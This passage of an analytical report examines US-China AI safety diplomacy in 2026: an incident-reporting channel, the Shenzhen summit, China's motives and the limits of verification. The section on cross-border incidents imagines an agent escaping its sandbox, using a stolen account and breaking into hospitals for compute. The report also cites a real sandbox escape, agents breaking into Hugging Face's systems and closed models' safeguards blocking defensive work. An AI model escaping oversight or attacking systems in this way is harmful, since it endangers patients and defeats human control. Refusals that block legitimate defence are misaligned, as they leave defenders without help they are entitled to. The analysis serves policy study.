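It is unclear whether the November session took place. On October 8 a reporter asked the foreign ministry when it would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told him to ask the department responsible, Beijing Daily reported. As late as November 24, Caixin described the session as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. The two sides may have met quietly, or counted their leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. Bessent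 had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. In October, officials had discussed AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without going into what the term meant, which is a difficulty because the Americans have named the dialogue after it.

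Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). If Xi agreed to that, the two countries have extended the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to all major military actions.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which comes after drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud. In it, Xi said that the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention weapons, and it records Xi's opinion rather than an agreement, although the account does use the word "agreed" for an action plan on the wider relationship. Xi's statement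 is far milder than the warning about human survival that the Party journal *Qiushi* had printed three days earlier.

Xi may have accepted Bessent's point in private, or Bessent may naturally have taken "under human control" to include the armed forces. But China declined to sign the 2024 blueprint on military AI, which covered human oversight. Voice of America also noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from Shenzhen contained the agreement Bessent described. For now, the nuclear promise is the only limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

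### Chips at the same table

He Lifeng and Bessent both have mainly economic jobs. The commerce ministry said it would follow up on AI through the same trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials therefore discuss both escaped AI models and tariffs. Diplomats and security officials held the earlier talks in Geneva.

The arrangement suits Beijing because China's leaders want the United States to loosen its chip controls, which matters a great deal for growth. Roytburg reports that this was among Xi's main requests in September. American officials defend the controls on security grounds, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold China back, and any new restriction presented as a safety measure will look similar. The foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, raised this worry at the UN Security Council in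 September, saying that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

Washington's brief ban in June on foreign access to Anthropic's best models strengthened this suspicion. China has since proposed export controls of its own, so each country now has restrictions it could offer to relax, although neither has publicly proposed such a trade.

However, Beijing hasn't made every safety measure depend on chips. In September it accepted the incident channel without winning looser chip controls. Washington then tightened its rules on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left open. China seems willing to take steps that require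 little sacrifice while these disputes continue. Limiting how capable its models may become would require a large sacrifice, and it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting that while Washington also limits its hardware.

### The calls to slow down

On September 23, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, addressed the Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and a global alert system would follow. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

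Chinese officials took up the points about risk but not the one about speed. Standing beside Trump the next day, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Chinese account of their talks, in which Xi suggested continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. A few days later China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The word "advancing" suggests that China was not considering a pause.

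The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng took the position closest to that of the American executives. Amodei had told the Security Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. At the November 3 press conference, Wang said much the same and called on countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and respond to risks, ifeng reported. But at the same event, Wang also promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes. The agency agreed with the executives about the problem and some of the remedies, while trying to keep AI development moving.

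China has good reasons to be wary of a slowdown. A simultaneous pause would preserve the American lead, and with fewer advanced chips China might find it harder to catch up afterwards. Officials who see falling behind as a danger in itself would also consider a pause harmful to security, regardless of its effect on safety. Wang, the Lawfare writer, sees the same fear of losing out in both countries.

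There is also a suspicion that American companies exaggerate the danger to keep competitors out. The suspicion isn't absurd. Roytburg points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and that only a few rich companies could easily afford the testing and verification they recommend. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the Security Council an example that supports the Chinese case well. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems, his team tried to defend the systems with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Wang Ruomeng may have been referring to this incident when mentioning a Chinese model that had helped in an international emergency.

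But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Altman's offer to slow down would cost OpenAI money if he kept it, and the break-in he was partly answering for was real. Chinese officials also can't easily claim that these dangers are invented, because TC260 had published its own list of them nine days before the Security Council met. The more defensible Chinese objection is about who would lose most from a pause.

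Beijing has never had to answer a US government proposal to slow AI development. On the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Bessent's plans for the dialogue include no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Refusing to slow down has therefore been easy for China, because the only Americans asking it to do so had no authority to offer anything in return.

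### When an incident crosses the border

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. What the two governments have made public is much thinner than that suggests:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, according to Bessent, with no shared definition |
| How quickly must a government give warning? | Bessent wants prompt warnings; there is no published deadline |
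| What must it disclose? | Nothing specific |
| Who answers? | Neither side has named an office |
| What follows an alert, or a failure to send one? | No stated duty to help, and no penalty |

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) raised the questions about staffing and what happens after an alert. Nothing announced at the meeting answered them.

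Suppose a Chinese company is testing an unreleased agent that is very good at finding software flaws. The agent escapes from its sandbox, rents servers in Virginia with a stolen account, and begins breaking into American hospitals to get more computing power. The escape is realistic enough, since MiniMax's M4 also escaped from a sandbox.

The channel connects two governments, so it is useless until the company notices the escape and tells Beijing. Chinese planners have only promised to encourage such reports, though general cybersecurity rules may require one once an agent has broken into someone's systems.

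Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the United States and who should report it. The vice premier's trade team runs the dialogue, but the CAC understands models better, and the Ministry of State Security would have its own views on whether to tell the Americans anything. An agent working at machine speed could infect hundreds more systems during a morning of consultation.

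The hospitals' defenders would want to know which flaws the agent is using and how to recognize its traffic. If the flaws are not public, describing them would give the American government a set of hacking tools and a good idea of how capable the Chinese model is. Beijing could report only that a model had escaped, and as far as outsiders can tell, that would satisfy the agreement.

Even a message this short might be valuable. American officials who see an attack from a Chinese system on their hospitals could easily assume that the Chinese state ordered it. Bessent has said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and a quick admission of an accident would help with that. But a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message, and the Americans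 would struggle to verify it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could matter more than the AI channel if the Pentagon suspected an attack.

No publicly known rule or agreement would require China to shut down the model, admit American investigators or pay for the damage, or require the United States to refrain from retaliating. If an American model reached Chinese hospitals, Washington would be equally free to say very little.

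In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported after speaking to people close to the negotiations that there had been too little time in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. Its article, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that they first define a major risk and a severe loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The writer argued that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

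This is a good argument for reporting near misses as well as disasters. But a penalty for staying silent would go well beyond what either government has accepted, because it would make voluntary reporting mandatory. The requirement would slow China's growth very little, since companies could keep training and releasing models as fast as before, provided someone reported any model that escaped control.

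In Caixin on November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested a harder subject for the next round: what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent expects the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, which leaves each free to ignore what it learns. Abiri's subject involves obligations, which could delay a product. Beijing already has a compulsory test for chatbots, so it can't easily object to the principle. It would have to decide whether to add dangerous capabilities to that test, and whether to do so before Washington does.

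## Why China takes part: four explanations

Chinese officials have signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risk, backed a safety network and agreed to a channel for AI incidents, but they have not accepted any international obligation that would hold back a Chinese model. Researchers and commentators attribute this record to four motives: real concern about advanced AI, standing in global rule-making, markets and influence in developing countries, and protection of Chinese industry from limits set by others. Any of these motives could lead China to send a vice minister to a summit, so the table lists evidence that would favour one over the rest.

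| Motive | Main premises | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Respected scientists and former officials fear a catastrophe, and leaders listen to them | Warnings in texts for Chinese readers; costly precautions |
| Standing | Countries that help write the rules gain status and can shape them | More effort on seats and spokespeople than on testing; coolness towards texts that others wrote |
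| Markets | Countries that adopt Chinese systems and standards keep buying them | Money and attention for the Global South; safety as a selling point |
| Protection | Binding limits would restrain China more than its rival | Support for principles but not for enforceable limits, especially limits that come with chip controls |

### Concern and standing

Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues make the fullest case that China takes part out of real concern. They argue that a few Chinese scientists and former officials worried about catastrophic risks early, used international meetings to make the subject respectable at home, and then built CnAISDA. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on AI principles that already called for AI to be safe and controllable. In 2024 Xue Lan led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

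Such concern can be self-interested. Writers at Tsinghua CISS, Fu's research centre, warn that small groups could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have, and point out that this would benefit neither China nor the United States.

Singer and colleagues describe only the experts' concern as "authentic". They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and they call the network a "passport" to those discussions. Their account therefore attributes China's participation to both the experts' concern and the leaders' desire for standing.

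*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) explains why standing matters. It cites a United Nations count in which 118 of 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them. A few countries therefore hold most of the "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of a debate.

A wish for international standing partly explains China's record. CnAISDA has famous spokespeople and no testing staff, and China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul without adopting their statement. But China signed the declaration at Bletchley, where Britain had set the agenda. A wish for standing also doesn't explain why CnAISDA's founders chose to emphasize catastrophic risk. France and India had just announced institutes that said nothing about losing control of AI, and China could have done the same. The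 founders' own worries better explain that choice.

### Markets

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy of relying less on Western technology while exporting AI infrastructure and standards, particularly to the Global South. Graylin and colleagues add a commercial reason. Chinese laboratories earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad.

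WAICO's training places and matching service fit this explanation well, and they also suit what many governments want. In the more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, governments gave priority to building AI capacity, while most submissions from non-government groups ranked safety first.

Chinese companies rarely advertise their safety test results, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by China Economic Review. They presumably would if safety were mainly a way to win customers. That motive also does not explain the talks with Washington or the scientists' dialogues with Western colleagues. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October could even cost Chinese companies some sales.

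### Protection from other countries' limits

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out the logic of the protection explanation. Countries that think they are in a race avoid binding limits because the limits might restrain them more than they restrain their rivals. On this reading, Chinese diplomats endorse responsible development in general but oppose any framework that could contain China's progress.

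Recent American policy gives them reason to be suspicious. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says three successive US administrations have treated China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

Events in September 2026 offer a rough test. On September 10 the Chinese news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to the translation in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Two days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. In it he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei wrote that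 such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Global Times had reported a warning of extinction before, so the chip restrictions probably caused most of the anger. Less than two weeks after the essay, Beijing agreed to an incident channel, which doesn't limit anyone's models. The protection explanation would predict this.

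A wish to avoid limits is less useful for explaining what Chinese institutions publish. TC260 and *Qiushi* have both published warnings about AI that improves itself and resists human control. A government that only wanted to avoid limits would have good reason not to publish such warnings, because foreigners can use them to argue for limits.

Graylin, who took part in the Shanghai conference, also disputes the common American belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. He calls it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. No US government has offered a mutual slowdown, so nobody knows whether he is right.

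### What officials tell readers at home

If Chinese officials used safety language only to please foreigners, they would have little need for it at home. Foreign researchers translate so many important texts that hardly any are purely domestic, but some are very unlikely to have been written with foreigners in mind. According to Singer and colleagues, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily after the Third Plenum in 2024 that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on the safety and controllability of general-purpose large models. The official explanation of the plenum's decision dealt with more ordinary concerns, such as jobs and privacy.

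In *How China Sees AI Safety*, Colville warns against assuming that Chinese and Western developers mean the same thing by "safety". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments in 2024 also contributed to the standard for content tests, which puts political risks first. China Media Project, which published the article, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural policy. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted official initiatives.

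Colville's warning doesn't apply to texts that describe the danger in detail. The commentary on the CAC's website about threats to human survival and TC260's passages on models that resist shutdown can't be about censorship. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 is also explicit, although *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. These texts make it hard to argue that China talks about catastrophic risk only to impress foreigners.

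The companies seem less worried. Jacquesthibs has the impression that they are starting to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", even though TC260 has warned that self-improving AI might escape human control.

### How Chinese media cover Western warnings

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) presents a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who collected more than 60 pieces from mainland Chinese media about four Western essays that all predict superintelligent AI within a few years. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between the United States and China, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* each drew more than 20 pieces. *Situational Awareness*, which calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, drew 13. *Superintelligence Strategy*, about how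 states might deter one another from building superintelligence, drew six.

Of the 61 main pieces, 85 percent took no position on the essay they covered. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and the two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers each. One user on the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car already going over a cliff.

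Competition between the two countries is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the pieces covering them mentioned it. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18 percent. One translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The financial news site Wallstreetcn published nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat. The study attributes such cuts mostly to self-censorship, because the originals are freely available in China and some writers discussed the sensitive passages openly.

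The study is good evidence that Chinese readers can learn about loss of control from popular media. It is weaker evidence that they agree with the warnings, because a writer who takes no position may be convinced, cautious or just looking for clicks. Four famous essays can't represent all coverage of AI risk, and the study didn't measure whether any official read the pieces. It came out in May, when its author saw no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI. By September, state media had a firm position on at least one of the essayists, Amodei.

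### Is the debate quiet because the state controls it?

In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Yaqiu Wang thinks this result may not reflect what people really believe. Censors have removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools, and others warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticized a proposed national cyber identification system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The state has also dismantled most of the independent groups that might turn private complaints into public pressure. Wang therefore attributes the lack of public opposition to "control, not consent", and wants American negotiators to remember that Beijing's priorities aren't necessarily those of the Chinese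 public.

Wang concedes that people can discuss job losses and scams, and that the state sometimes responds. The best reply is that warnings of human extinction also circulate widely in China, and that experts can influence policy without organizing a protest. Logogram points to Sheehan's work on how a "world of ideas" outside government inspires and shapes Chinese rules.

Both sides are partly right, because censors treat some subjects more strictly than others. Chinese writers can say that a machine might kill everyone, but they take a much greater risk if they say that the state misuses AI. For example, in a viral post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu writes frankly that AI will soon match his own skills and that competition leaves him no choice but to keep building it. He suggests that society may end up with either communism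 or rule by a few technology companies, but cuts short his description of communism because, he says, he is worried about the censors. He later attacks Anthropic, a much safer target, at length.

Chinese scientists can alert the leadership to a danger, but if leaders ignore them, no independent movement can take up the cause. This matters for the explanation that China takes part out of concern.

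### Hopeful words and missing costs

MIRI takes the most hopeful view, arguing in its memo that China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. In 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The statements MIRI quotes show that a Chinese negotiator could agree to discuss loss of control without contradicting the leadership.

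But foreigners were an important audience for nearly all of the memo's thirteen entries, which include speeches at the United Nations and Davos. TC260's framework is the clearest exception. The memo leaves out the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which would have been stronger evidence.

The best reply is in an AI Frontiers article from the year before, which found little substantive action behind the statements and noted that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies have made some progress since then, as DeepSeek has published a risk policy, but the government has done less.

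No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have made a company delay a model because of catastrophic risk. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and MiniMax restricted M4, but both companies presented this as their own decision. Officials may have pressed them privately, or may think no model is dangerous enough yet. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late for other reasons. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), Washington has restricted access to overseas data centres, and American companies are making it harder for others to train on their models' answers.

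The government does accept economic costs for other goals. Content tests burden every major chatbot company, the job guidelines call for slower AI adoption in some industries, and the proposed export controls could reduce sales. Someone who thinks the leaders' concern is sincere could answer that the leaders expect the worst dangers later, or think it useless to act alone while American laboratories are ahead. That is reasonable, but leaders who weren't worried would behave in much the same way. The United States hasn't accepted burdensome international duties either, so China's failure on this test doesn't show that its leaders are unusually insincere.

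### Could either country accept outside checks?

An agreement to limit AI would be worth little if each side could secretly break it. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that China "cannot accept" checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry through a treaty. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present.

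Some outside scrutiny of Chinese models is already possible, so "cannot" is too strong for China. Anyone can examine the weights of many of its best models, DeepSeek has paid an outside organization to test one and publish the results, and Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments. At the Shanghai conference, several Chinese participants told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

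These measures fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Concordia AI had only a customer's access to DeepSeek's model. A common standard would specify how each country should test, but wouldn't prove that a country had tested its most capable unreleased model. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and China has proposed nothing similar, according to The Straits Times. Chatham House is probably right about the most intrusive checks, at least for now, but it gives no evidence that Beijing has rejected a specific proposal.

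Verification could also fail inside China. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might break down, points out that Chinese regulators often enforce AI rules in selective, uneven campaigns that follow political orders. Even if the leadership signed a treaty in good faith, officials might enforce it strictly for six months and then turn to something else.

Washington would probably refuse intrusive checks too. American companies keep their best models' weights secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be very unlikely to show them to Chinese inspectors. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the White House has rejected global governance of AI. Many of the Chinese people Graylin met doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

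Graylin prefers arrangements that need less trust. The two countries could agree on a vocabulary for incidents, use the same tests and recognize each other's results. He cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while they were adversaries.

### Which explanations can be true together

Concern about AI risk and a desire for international standing can both explain China's participation, because they can motivate different people. The scientists needed official support to build an institution, and the government needed respected scientists to represent it abroad. Standing and commercial interests are hard to separate in WAICO, which gives China a leading role and its companies useful contacts. An official can also fear losing control of AI while distrusting limits proposed by a country that restricts China's access to chips.

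The explanations conflict when each is treated as the government's main motive. Suppose Washington offered equal, verified limits on the most dangerous capabilities and agreed to relax its chip controls. Leaders driven mainly by concern about AI's risks would negotiate seriously, while leaders who mainly wanted to protect Chinese industry would probably refuse, because equal limits could preserve the American lead. Beijing's response would help show which motive matters more, but it has never had to answer such an offer.

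Open-weight models bring concern about safety into conflict with the pursuit of markets. If a model were popular abroad and could help an amateur make a pathogen, officials would have to choose between restricting it and letting it spread. GLM-5.3 posed a milder version of this problem because of its hacking skills, and Z.ai soon published its weights anyway. The October draft also favours markets by treating open releases leniently. Neither case involved a known biological danger on that scale, so officials might still choose differently if they faced one.

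Graylin agrees with sceptics about China's motives but thinks they are wrong about the consequences, because an arrangement can be useful even if Beijing joins it for selfish reasons. That is true of a shared vocabulary for describing incidents, which neither side gains much by abusing. Motives matter far more for a limit on capabilities, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead.
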